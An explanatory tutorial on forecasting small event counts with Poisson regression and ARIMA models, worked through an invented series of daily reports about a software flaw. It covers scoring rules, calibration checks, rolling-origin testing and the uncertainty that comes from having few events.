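# Poisson regression and ARIMA models for forecasting rare event counts

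## Event counts, rates and the two kinds of model

Accidents at a road junction, cases of a rare disease, pump failures and published reports about a software flaw can all be recorded by date as a series of small whole numbers, most of them zero. Forecasting such a series means estimating how many events will occur in the next day or week, and ideally the probability of each possible number. Two families of statistical model are used for such forecasts. Count models, of which Poisson regression is the simplest, assign a probability to each possible number of events. ARIMA models predict a series from its own recent past and treat the numbers as points on a continuous scale.

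*Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) applies both kinds of model to sightings of software vulnerabilities. A sighting is a dated record that someone discussed, scanned for or exploited a particular flaw. For many flaws, only 10 to 30 days of data were available, which is very little for any statistical model.

### From events to a count series

King (1988), in *Statistical Models for Political Science Event Counts*, defined an event count as a variable that measures how many times some event occurs. The data usually start as a list of dates and times. An analyst turns the list into a count series by dividing time into consecutive aggregation windows of equal length (an hour, a day or a week) and counting the events in each. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy add up a flaw's daily sightings across their sources, which include exploit databases and posts on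 the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried (2017), in *tscount*, give hospital admissions per day, stock market transactions per minute and defective items per hour as other examples.

Adding events up into daily counts discards their times within the day. Two reports at nine in the morning and two reports twelve hours apart both become a 2. An event log has no entries for quiet days, so the analyst has to fill in the zeros from the calendar. A day when the collecting software was down then looks the same as a day when nothing happened. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy advise checking for missing days and duplicate reports before fitting a model.

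The rate is the expected number of events per unit of time. The expected count for a time window, usually written μ, is the rate multiplied by the length of the window.

Here is a small invented series: daily reports about one software flaw over four weeks.

| Week | Reports on each day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 2 0 0 0 0 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 | 3 |

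Over the 28 days, 8 events occurred on 5 days, and the other 23 days had none. The mean is 8/28, or 0.286 events a day. The squared distances from that mean add up to 13.71, and dividing by 27 (one less than the number of days) gives a variance of 0.508.

### Where the Poisson distribution comes from

Suppose the flaw attracts reports at a steady 0.286 a day. Cut the day into n equal slices, so short that no slice can hold two reports, and give each slice the same small chance p = μ/n of holding one. If the slices are independent of each other, the probability of exactly k reports in the day is the binomial one:

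P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × (μ/n)^k × (1 − μ/n)^(n − k)

Now make the slices shorter and shorter. The factor n!/(n − k)! is a product of k numbers all close to n, so it cancels against the n^k underneath and leaves μ^k/k!. The last factor, (1 − μ/n)^(n − k), tends to e^(−μ). What remains is the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!,  for k = 0, 1, 2, …

With only 24 hourly slices, the chance of a day with no reports is (1 − 0.0119)^24 = 0.750, already close to the Poisson limit of e^(−0.286) = 0.751.

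The same slices show why the mean equals the variance. A slice that holds one report with probability p, and otherwise none, has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The n slices are independent, so their variances add, and the whole day has mean np = μ and variance np(1 − p) = μ(1 − μ/n). As n grows, the term in brackets approaches one and the variance approaches μ. The single parameter μ therefore sets both the centre and the width of the distribution, which is convenient but also a strong restriction.

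The argument also works when the slices have unequal chances. Le Cam's theorem shows that the absolute differences between the true and Poisson probabilities, summed over every possible count, total less than twice the sum of the squared chances. For 24 slices with a chance of 0.0119 each, that limit is 0.007. The assumption that slices are independent matters much more, and it can fail. One large earthquake raises the chance of another, and one blog post about a flaw can prompt five more.

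Where independence does roughly hold, the fit can be startlingly good. During the Second World War 537 flying bombs hit a part of south London that analysts later divided into 576 small squares, an average of 0.93 hits per square. The Poisson formula predicts 226.7 squares with no hit and 98.6 with exactly two. The real figures were 229 and 93. (These are counts over space rather than time, but the derivation is the same with patches of ground in place of slices of the day.)

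The invented series fits less well:

| Reports in a day | Days observed | Days expected under a Poisson with mean 0.286 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0.09 |

The data have about two more days without reports than a Poisson model predicts, fewer days with a single report, and one day with three reports, which the model predicts about once in 320 days. These differences make the variance (0.508) larger than the mean (0.286), which is called overdispersion. Because only five days had any reports, the overdispersion could still be due to chance.

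The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the same model applies to longer windows. At this daily rate, the expected count for a week is 7 × 0.286 ≈ 2, so the chance of no reports is e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 and the chance of at least one is 0.86.

### Why small counts differ from large ones

Most ordinary forecasting software is based on the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, explains that people use it even for sales figures, which are whole numbers, because it works and keeps the mathematics manageable. The chapter then compares simulated sales from a Poisson and a normal distribution. The two series look much the same at 20 units a month, but at 0.2 units a month the normal series is full of fractions and negative sales.

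For the invented series, a normal curve with mean 0.286 and the matching Poisson variance, also 0.286, puts about 30% of its probability below zero, though counts cannot be negative. With a mean and variance of 20, the share is about four in a million.

Shape matters too. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lists the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution as √μ and its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, as 1/√μ. (A symmetric bell curve has skewness zero.)

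| Expected count | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.286 | 0.53 | 187% | 1.87 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 22% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.10 |

As the mean count rises, the spread grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the mean, and the distribution becomes less skewed. An error band of the same width around a quiet week and a busy one will therefore be wrong for at least one of them. When the mean is low, nearly all surprising counts are high ones, because a count cannot fall below zero.

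There is no sharp line between small and large counts. The textbook section *Time series of counts* gives a cautious threshold, treating counts as continuous when the smallest value in the series is at least 100, because the gaps between whole numbers then make no perceivable difference to a forecast. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, found that normal approximations improve steadily as the mean rises, but much more slowly for high quantiles, which people worried about accidents or outbreaks often want to know, than for the median. Instead of a threshold, Bisaglia and Gerolimetto (2015), in *Forecasting integer autoregressive processes of order 1*, prefer the statistician Chris Chatfield's principle that a good model should be unable to predict values that break known constraints. Under that principle, only large counts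 can be treated as continuous.

For the purpose of choosing a model, an event is "rare" when its expected count per window is low. The flaw in the example is rare by the day (0.286 expected) but much less so by the week (2 expected). *Count data and intermittent demand* makes the same point about shops, where a product with high weekly sales may have low daily sales and hourly sales that are mostly zero. Under a Poisson distribution, zero is the most likely count when the expected count is below 1, and it is more likely than all other counts combined when the expected count is below 0.69. An event that has never happened is a different problem, because its average count is zero and a model that learns only from that record can only predict more zeros.

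### Two models, two questions

Poisson regression lets the mean of a Poisson distribution vary with covariates, which are measured quantities such as the day of the week or the severity of a flaw. The logarithm of the expected count is a linear function of the covariates, with coefficients estimated from past data. The forecast gives a probability for each possible count: 0, 1, 2 and so on. With no covariates, it is the Poisson distribution above, with the same mean every day.

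An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model predicts the next value in a series from recent values and the model's recent errors. If the series drifts, the model first uses differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The errors usually follow a normal distribution. SARIMAX, the version Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used, adds seasonal terms and outside covariates.

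People often present these two as rivals, "Poisson or ARIMA", and the contrast runs two separate questions together. What distribution do the counts follow around their expected value? And does the past of the series carry information about its future? Homburg and colleagues keep the two apart in the design of their study. They start from Poisson counts in which each value depends on the one before, then change the distribution (more spread, more zeros, an upper limit) or the dependence (longer memory, trend, season). Laying the questions crosswise gives four kinds of model:

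| | Past counts play no part | Past counts enter the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | Ordinary linear regression | ARIMA |
| Count distribution | Poisson regression | Autoregressive count models |

"Poisson or ARIMA" compares models from opposite corners of this table, which differ in both their distribution and their use of past counts. If Poisson regression forecasts better on some dataset, the reason could be its better distribution or that it ignores past counts that were mostly noise, and we can't determine which from the comparison alone.

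Liboschik and colleagues want a model for count series to meet both demands, respecting non-negative whole numbers and capturing the dependence between them. They warn that adding yesterday's count as a covariate in standard regression software can work for simple cases, but the software treats the observations as independent, so the fit may be invalid. In *Count Time Series*, a review of the field, Davis, Fokianos and colleagues (2021) point out that autoregressive moving-average models dominate work on normally distributed series, while no single class dominates for count series, the bottom right corner of the table. That may be part of why people so often use Poisson regression or ARIMA instead.

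The distribution of the counts does not depend on the order of the days. If the 28 days in the example are shuffled, the mean is still 0.286, the variance is still 0.508 and 23 days still have no events. A Poisson regression without covariates therefore gives the same forecast as before, but an ARIMA model generally does not, because its forecast depends on the order of the days.

The order of the daily counts gives little evidence of a pattern. The correlation between one day's count and the next, the lag-one autocorrelation, is −0.17. In a series of 28 unrelated values, chance alone commonly produces correlations between about −0.38 and 0.38. The correlation at a distance of five days is 0.25, also within that range, so the spacing of the active days, which fall 6, 5, 6 and 5 days apart, is not strong enough evidence of a rhythm to base a forecast on.

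The two questions overlap when events depend on each other, and the length of the counting window affects which question the dependence falls under. Suppose one report on day 25 prompted the other two. Daily data would show only an unusually high count, which concerns the distribution, but hourly data could show several busy hours close together, which concerns how the series depends on its past.

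### Forecasting a count or forecasting an event

Some forecasts estimate only whether an event will happen at all, which is a simpler problem. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public scheme for scoring software flaws, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy distinguish this from their own aim, which is to forecast how much observable activity a flaw will attract over time.

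A count forecast also gives the probability of at least one event, which is one minus the probability of zero events. For a Poisson count with mean μ, this is 1 − e^(−μ). When μ is small, the expected count and the probability of at least one event are close. In the example, they are 0.286 and 0.25 for a day, but 2 and 0.86 for a week, when confusing them would be a serious mistake.

The average count alone does not determine the chance of at least one event. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares a product that sells one unit every ten weeks with another that sells ten units at once every hundred weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, but the chance of any sale in a given week is 10% for the first and 1% for the second, and a shopkeeper would stock them very differently.

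Inferring a count from a probability is just as hard, because the probability of "at least one" event doesn't distinguish one event from a dozen. A security team deciding whether to patch a flaw may need only the 0.86 probability of at least one report, but a team deciding how many analysts to put on shift needs the probabilities of high counts. Under the same Poisson forecast, the chance of five or more reports next week is about 0.05.

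## How to score a forecast of small counts

The simplest check on a forecast is to average its errors. The mean absolute error (MAE, also called MAD) is the average distance between the forecast and the actual count. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared distances. In the 28-day example, suppose one forecaster predicts zero reports every day and another predicts the mean, 0.286.

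| Forecast for every day | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.286 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

On absolute error, the forecaster who says nothing will ever happen wins easily. On squared error, the order reverses.

### Why zero wins on absolute error

Suppose the first forecaster raises the forecast from 0 to 0.01. The absolute error grows by 0.01 on each of the 23 quiet days and shrinks by 0.01 on each of the 5 active days, so the total gets worse by 0.18. The MAE is always smallest at the median, the middle value when the days are sorted by count, and here the median is zero. The MSE is smallest at the mean, where the errors above and below the forecast cancel out.

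Steve Morlidge, quoted in O'Reilly's *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, notes that when at least half the periods are zero, a constant forecast of zero has the lowest average absolute error however large the other values are. If day 25 had brought 300 reports instead of 3, a forecast of zero would still have the lowest error. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) note in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* that the median of a Poisson distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at a mean of 0.69. A forecast of zero therefore also has the lowest expected MAE for any Poisson count with a mean below 0.69.

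Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, found the same reversal between MAE and MSE in simulated sales over 100,000 periods. The product sold in about one period out of five, almost always a single unit. Always forecasting zero had an MAE of 0.20, against 0.32 for Croston's method, a standard technique for products that sell rarely. Croston's method had the lower MSE, 0.16 against 0.20.

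In another simulation, where sales came in streaks, the MSE ranked a running average that gives more weight to recent periods above Croston's method. Prestwich and colleagues count this as a failure of the MSE because they assumed from the start that Croston's method is better. Their conclusion is doubtful, because a method that follows recent sales should forecast the next period better when sales come in streaks.

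### Percentage and scaled errors

Percentage error divides each error by the actual count, which is zero on 23 of the example's 28 days, so the average is undefined. Some software leaves those days out, but *Error measures*, from the same textbook as *Count data and intermittent demand*, objects that this treats the forecast as irrelevant whenever nothing happens. On the five remaining days, a forecast of one report every day would have an average error of 23%, against 78% for a forecast of the mean, even though it predicts 28 reports over the four weeks and there were only 8. A "symmetric" version divides by the average of the forecast and the count. On a day with no reports, it gives every forecast above zero an error of 200%, whether the forecast was 0.1 or 100.

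Two other measures avoid the problem of zeros. The weighted percentage error (wMAPE) divides the MAE by the mean count. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides it by the average size of the change from one period to the next in the data used for fitting. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced the MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and considered it the best measure available. It stays finite unless the series never changes. But both measures divide the MAE by the same number for every forecast, so they rank forecasts exactly as the MAE does. In the example, always forecasting zero has a wMAPE of 100% and a MASE of 0.48, while forecasting the mean has a wMAPE of 164% and a MASE of 0.79.

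Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, concludes that MAD, MASE and wMAPE are all unsuitable for count data. Low counts are skewed, so their median is usually below their mean, and tuning a model to minimise any of these measures can produce forecasts that are systematically too low. Kolassa's slides for a talk on the same work, *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (2016), include three Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. A forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAD for all three, even though the third series averages twelve times as many events as the first. Absolute error is suitable for forecasting the median, but the median of a rare daily count is nearly always zero, so forecasting it doesn't require a model.

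Kolassa recommends the MSE for point forecasts. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models*, describe an alternative, the Poisson score:

S(x, y) = x − y log x

Here x is the forecast mean and y is the count. Like squared error, this score is lowest on average when x is the true mean, but it penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. Forecasts of 0.086 and 0.486 are both 0.2 away from the mean in the example, so they have the same MSE. Their Poisson scores are 0.79 and 0.69, against 0.64 for the mean, so the underestimate raises the score about three times as much as the overestimate. A forecast of zero gets an infinite score if any event occurs. Brehmer and colleagues consider this emphasis on low rates more relevant to earthquakes, where precautions can be worth taking even when the expected number is tiny.

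### Scoring the whole distribution

Even a perfect forecast of the mean doesn't give the chance of an unusually high count. Kolassa compares a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial one, which has a longer tail. Both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0, so they give the same point forecasts, and the MAE and MSE can't distinguish between them. Yet the chance of more than three events is 0.0008 under the Poisson and 0.026 under the negative binomial, about 34 times as high.

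A scoring rule avoids this by giving a penalty R(P, y) to a whole forecast distribution P once the count y is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they really believe. For a penalty, that means that if counts Y come from a distribution Q, then

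E[R(Q, Y)] ≤ E[R(P, Y)] for every forecast P

The rule is strictly proper if no forecast other than Q reaches the minimum.

An improper scoring rule is easy to invent by accident. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the true chance of a quiet day is 0.75. A forecaster who states a chance of q has an expected penalty of 0.75(1 − q) + 0.25q, or 0.75 − 0.5q. Stating the true chance gives an expected penalty of 0.375, but claiming certainty lowers it to 0.25, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

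The logarithmic score fixes this by using the logarithm of the probability:

R(P, y) = −log p(y)

The expected penalty in the same example is −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q), which is smallest at exactly q = 0.75.

The CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the forecast probability of a count of x or less. It compares F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual count:

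CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

The term 1(y ≤ x) equals one if y is at most x, and zero otherwise. For a count distribution, F is flat between whole numbers, so the area under the curve is a row of rectangles of width one. The integral becomes a sum, the ranked probability score:

RPS = Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²,  for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here is the sum for the Poisson forecast with mean 0.286, on a day with no reports and on a day with three:

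| k | F(k) | Term if the count is 0 | Term if the count is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7515 | (0.7515 − 1)² = 0.0618 | 0.7515² = 0.5647 |
| 1 | 0.9662 | (0.9662 − 1)² = 0.0011 | 0.9662² = 0.9335 |
| 2 | 0.9969 | 0.0000 | 0.9969² = 0.9937 |
| 3 or more | 0.9998 or higher | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Total | | 0.063 | 2.492 |

The logarithmic scores are −log 0.7515 = 0.29 for no reports and −log 0.00292 = 5.84 for three.

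If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is the absolute error. Always forecasting zero therefore averages 0.286 over the 28 days, which no longer beats the Poisson forecast's average of 0.255. The zero forecast's logarithmic score is infinite because it gave no probability to the counts observed on the five days with events.

The two scores differ most on extreme counts. If there had been six reports on the worst day instead of three, the CRPS for that day would rise by 3.0 and the logarithmic score by 8.5. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe the logarithmic score as penalizing overconfidence severely and being sensitive to outliers. These properties are useful if the forecast is meant to warn of bad days, but they also mean that a single day can determine which forecast scores better.

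CRPS makes it easier to compare count models with ARIMA because it is measured in events for both. Their logarithmic scores aren't directly comparable, since a normal distribution gives each whole number a density rather than a probability. A normal forecast with mean and variance 0.286 has a CRPS of 0.184 on a day with no events, about three times the Poisson figure, because it spreads probability over fractions and negative numbers. Its average CRPS over the 28 days is 0.34, which is worse than always forecasting zero.

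No score has a fixed threshold for a good forecast. Even an exactly correct Poisson forecast would have an expected CRPS of 0.22 for the daily count and 0.77 for the weekly count, whose mean is 2. Tichy and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to skill. In their retail example, an average error of 70% of mean sales is excellent for a product that sells about one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. They group forecasts by predicted value and compare each group with what an ideal forecast could achieve.

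### Calibration and the PIT

A proper score shows which forecast did better, but little about what is wrong with the worse one. Calibration is a more direct check. Outcomes that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. But calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose reports arrive only on weekdays, and a forecaster issues the same long-run distribution every day. The forecasts are calibrated on average, but someone who accounts for the day of the week can give much narrower ones. Bosse and colleagues call this narrowness sharpness, and the usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

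The standard tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), which replaces each observation y with F(y), its position in that day's forecast distribution. If the quantity is continuous and the forecasts are correct, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape means too many observations fell in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope usually means bias.

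The plain PIT does not work for counts. Under the Poisson forecast, every day with no events gets the value F(0) = 0.751, and no day can get a lower one, so the histogram would be empty below that value even if the forecast were perfect.

One remedy is to draw a random number for each day, uniformly from the interval between F(y − 1) and F(y), taking F(−1) as zero. A day with no reports gives a number between 0 and 0.751, a day with one report gives a number between 0.751 and 0.966, and so on. Each interval's width equals the forecast probability of that count, so if the forecast is right, each interval receives the correct share of days and the histogram is flat again, apart from chance. The drawback is that a second set of draws gives a different histogram, which can matter a lot with 28 observations.

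Czado, Gneiting and Held removed the randomness in *Predictive model assessment for count data* (2009), and Paul and Meyer programmed their version for the R package surveillance. It spreads each day's weight evenly over the whole interval instead of drawing one point from it. In the formula that *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) adapts from it, the share of a day's weight lying below u is

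- 0, if u ≤ F(y − 1)
- [u − F(y − 1)] / [F(y) − F(y − 1)], if u is between F(y − 1) and F(y)
- 1, if u ≥ F(y)

The height of each bar is the difference between the shares at its two bin edges, averaged over all days. In the example, which has ten bins, the first seven bars each hold 10.9% of the weight and the last three hold 8.0%, 5.0% and 10.4%. A flat histogram would have 10% in each. The dip and the final rise reflect the same shortage of single-report days and excess of busier days as before, which could still be due to chance.

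### Why interval coverage looks too good

Another common check is to count how often the outcome falls inside the forecast's 80% or 95% interval. Small counts make this hard to interpret, because an interval can only grow by a whole number at a time. These are the central intervals of the Poisson forecast, which run between matching lower and upper quantiles:

| Nominal level | Interval | Forecast probability of the interval | Share of the 28 days inside |
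|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 only | 75% | 82% |
| 80% | 0 to 1 | 97% | 93% |
| 90% | 0 to 1 | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 0 to 2 | 99.7% | 96% |

In the last row, the 95% interval contained 96% of days, but the forecast gave that interval a probability of 99.7%. Even one miss in 28 days, the day with three reports, is more than the forecast predicts. Coverage should be compared with the probability the forecast gave the interval, because comparing it with the nominal level hides this problem.

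Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, show that exact 95% coverage is generally impossible for a discrete-valued series, however long it is. In their example, an air quality index has six levels, and the most natural sets of levels have probabilities of 0.89 and 0.98. They suggest first choosing the outcomes that matter, such as five or more reports, and then estimating their probability along with its uncertainty.

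The many zeros add to the problem. Any interval that includes zero covers all 23 quiet days, so a forecaster who is certain that nothing will happen gets 82% coverage with an interval of zero width. Checking coverage only on the active days repeats the mistake of dropping zeros from percentage errors and favours whoever predicts high counts every day.

The same inflation appears in real data. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, forecast weekly syphilis cases in Japan's 47 prefectures, where 45% of the counts were zero. The 50% intervals covered 78% of outcomes one week ahead, in line with the 79% probability the model assigned to them. The forecasts for single prefectures were close to calibrated, but the 95% interval for the national total covered only 83% of weeks. This was partly because reporting fell everywhere at once during holidays,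 while the model treated the prefectures as independent given their past.

### Testing on later data

All the scores for the example so far are flawed because the mean of 0.286 comes from the same 28 days it was scored on, including the day with three reports. A forecaster on day 24 could not have known the count for day 25.

Rolling-origin testing removes this advantage. An analyst fits the model to the first part of the series, forecasts the next period and scores the forecast. The analyst then adds that period to the data, refits the model and repeats until the end of the series. Hyndman and Koehler distinguish this design, which forecasts a fixed distance ahead from many starting dates, from one that makes all its forecasts from a single starting date. A single starting date tests the model only once at each distance, so one unusual week can dominate the result.

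In the example, the first fit could use days 1 to 14, which had 4 reports, giving a Poisson mean of 4/14 = 0.286 for day 15. After five more days without reports, the estimate for day 20 is 4/19 = 0.211. The estimate for day 25 is 5/24 = 0.208, and after three reports that day it rises to 8/25 = 0.320. The average logarithmic score over the 14 forecasts is 0.83. Using the 28-day mean throughout would have given 0.77 on the same days, making the forecast look better than it was, because that mean includes counts from after each forecast was made.

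Day 25 alone accounts for 58% of the total penalty. If two models were tested on these 14 days, the difference between their scores would depend mainly on the probability each gave to a count of three on that day, which is far too little evidence to rank them. A reliable comparison needs many more dates, or many similar series. Starting earlier is risky because a Poisson model fitted to days 1 and 2 alone would estimate a rate of zero and receive an infinite logarithmic score for the report on day 3.

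Every choice based on the data belongs inside the evaluation loop, including which covariates to use and whether to difference the series. Covariates must have the values that were known on the forecast date. If someone revised a flaw's severity score on day 20, the forecast for day 15 has to use the old score.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international testing project, runs what Brehmer and colleagues describe as prospective tests, which use only data gathered after a model was submitted. The modeller therefore makes choices before the outcomes exist, whereas in a rolling-origin test the modeller may already have seen them.

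## How Poisson regression works

So far the example has used the same expected count, μ, for every day. Poisson regression lets it vary with covariates:

log μ = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

Each x is a covariate, such as a variable that equals 1 on weekends and 0 on weekdays. The intercept β0 is the logarithm of the expected count when every covariate is zero.

### What the logarithm does

Undoing the logarithm gives μ = e^(β0) × e^(β1x1) × e^(β2x2) and so on. A power of e is always positive, so the model can't predict a negative mean. In a straight-line model, an expected count of 0.286 that fell by 0.1 a week would be below zero after three weeks.

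The logarithm also makes effects multiply. Adding one unit to x1 multiplies the expected count by e^(β1), called the rate ratio, whatever the values of the other covariates. If β1 is 0.69, the expected count doubles. A covariate that doubles the rate and another that triples it together raise it sixfold. Multiplying effects is often a sensible assumption, but some effects add instead, such as the expected counts from two separate groups of people who report a flaw.

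Poisson regression takes the logarithm of the mean, not of the counts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Some analysts avoid this problem by fitting an ordinary regression to log(y + 1). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) objects that such a regression can't easily give the probability of at least one event. This approach can also get the mean badly wrong. In the 28-day example, log(y + 1) averages 0.163, which converts back to 0.177 reports a day, 38% below the actual average.

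### Fitting the coefficients

The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that give the observed counts the highest probability. If the days are independent, their Poisson probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the product is

ℓ(β) = Σ [y_t log μ_t − μ_t − log(y_t!)]

The last term doesn't depend on the coefficients. The other two are the Poisson score with its sign reversed, so maximum likelihood finds the coefficients with the best Poisson score on past data.

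At the maximum, the slope of ℓ is zero in every direction. This gives one score equation for each coefficient:

Σ x_t (y_t − μ_t) = 0

For the intercept, x_t is 1 every day, so the fitted counts must add up to the observed total. For a covariate that is either 0 or 1, the fitted counts on the days when it is 1 must also add up to the observed total for those days.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether reports became more frequent in the second half of the example. The analyst sets x to 0 for days 1 to 14 and to 1 for days 15 to 28. Each half had 4 reports, so the score equations give μ = 4/14 = 0.286 in both. The intercept is log 0.286 = −1.253, β1 is 0, and the rate ratio is 1.

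Most models have no such shortcut, so software uses iteratively reweighted least squares, which turns the problem into a series of ordinary weighted regressions. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *ppmlhdfe*, give the version for Poisson regression:

1. Use the current coefficients to calculate η_t, the right-hand side of the model, and μ_t = e^(η_t) for each day.
2. Calculate a working response, z_t = η_t + (y_t − μ_t)/μ_t.
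3. Regress z_t on the covariates, giving each day the weight μ_t.
4. Repeat with the new coefficients until they stop changing.

The working response is a straight-line approximation to the logarithm of the count, and it stays finite when the count is zero. Its variance is 1/μ_t, so it is more precise on days with higher expected counts, and the fit gives those days more weight.

In the example, starting with both coefficients at zero makes every μ_t equal to 1. All the weights are then 1, and z_t is y_t − 1. The average of z_t is (4 − 14)/14 = −0.714 in each half, so the first step gives β0 = −0.714 and β1 = 0. The next three steps move β0 to −1.131, −1.246 and −1.253, where it settles.

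Sometimes a coefficient has no finite estimate. Suppose the analyst gives each day of the week its own coefficient. No reports arrived on the first or fifth day of any week, so the score equations require a fitted total of exactly zero on those days, which would take a coefficient of minus infinity. Correia and colleagues warn that software may then fail to converge or may converge to the wrong estimates. This can easily happen with sparse data, and the resulting model would treat a report on the first day of next week as practically impossible.

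### Offsets for unequal exposure

Counts from a full day and a half day aren't directly comparable. If E_t is the exposure, meaning the length of time or size of population observed, the expected count is E_t times the rate. Taking logarithms gives

log μ_t = log E_t + β0 + β1x1 + …

The term log E_t is the offset. Its coefficient stays fixed at one, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count.

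Suppose the collecting software had worked on only 7 of the last 14 days in the example. Four reports in 7 days is a rate of 0.571 a day, so the rate ratio is 2. Without the offset, the model would treat the 7 missing days as days with no reports and give a ratio of 1.

*Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying (IRS) efficiently?* uses the logarithm of the district's population as the offset in its analysis of monthly malaria cases in Côte d'Ivoire. In vaccine trials, the exposure is the total time participants were at risk. A forecast also needs the future exposure, which is easy to calculate for calendar days but may itself be a forecast for a population.

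### Events matter more than days

A rate ratio of 1 might suggest that nothing changed between the two halves of the example. But the logarithm of a Poisson count c has a variance of roughly 1/c, so the logarithm of the ratio has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 and a standard error of √0.5 = 0.71. The 95% interval for the ratio is

e^(0 ± 1.96 × 0.71) = 0.25 to 4.0

The data are therefore compatible with the rate having quadrupled or having fallen by three quarters.

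Even this interval is a little too narrow. Wei, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, compared it with an exact method based on how a fixed total of cases divides between two groups. With ten cases in total, the coverage of the approximate 95% interval fell as low as 87% for some true values, while the coverage of the exact interval never fell below 96%. For a 4–4 split, the exact interval runs from 0.19 to 5.4. The approximate interval couldn't be calculated if either half had no events.

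The number of days appears nowhere in this calculation. Armstrong, Gasparrini and colleagues (2020), in *Sample size issues in time series regressions of counts on environmental exposures*, give a more general approximation:

standard error of β1 ≈ 1 / (√(total events) × standard deviation of x)

In the example, the standard deviation of x is 0.5 and there are 8 events, so the standard error is again 0.71. Splitting the 28 days into 672 hours, or combining them into 4 weeks, leaves it unchanged. Watching the flaw for longer reduces the standard error only because more reports arrive.

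Even in a large study, the precision of a rate ratio depends on the number of events. Wei and colleagues include a trial with nearly 27,000 people in two groups, where 21 vaccinated people and 95 people given a placebo fell ill. If the two groups had the same total time at risk, the rate ratio is 0.22. Its logarithm has a standard error of √(1/21 + 1/95) = 0.24, most of which comes from the 21 cases in the vaccinated group.

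Armstrong and colleagues also show how to calculate how many events a study needs. An analyst would need about 65 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate between two equal periods, at the usual 5% significance level. At two reports a week, that takes about 33 weeks. Detecting a 50% increase would take about 190 events, or nearly two years. With only 8 events, the rate would have to change roughly sevenfold for the same chance of detection.

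Adding correlated covariates makes this harder. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* recommends including both a time trend and a 0/1 covariate that marks the period after an intervention. In the example, day number explains 75% of the variation in the 0/1 covariate, so including both would double the standard error to about 1.4. The 95% interval would then run from a sixteenth of the estimate to 16 times the estimate.

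### From a mean to a forecast distribution

The Poisson formula turns the model's expected count into a probability for every possible count, as in the earlier forecast for next week, which had a mean of 2.

That forecast treats the rate as known. But 8 events give the logarithm of the rate a standard error of 1/√8 = 0.35, so the 95% interval for next week's expected count runs from 1 to 4. The probabilities change a lot over that range:

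| Reports next week | If the mean is 1 | If the mean is 2 | If the mean is 4 | Averaged over plausible means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 or more | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The last column weights the possible means by a gamma distribution (a skewed curve over positive numbers) with mean 2 and variance 0.5. Allowing for uncertainty about the mean makes both quiet weeks and very busy weeks more likely.

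The interval from 1 to 4 is a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the expected count. A prediction interval also includes the randomness of the events, so it describes the count that will occur. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) uses prediction intervals because the case numbers were low and noisy. Its method draws many plausible sets of model parameters, then simulates counts from each set.

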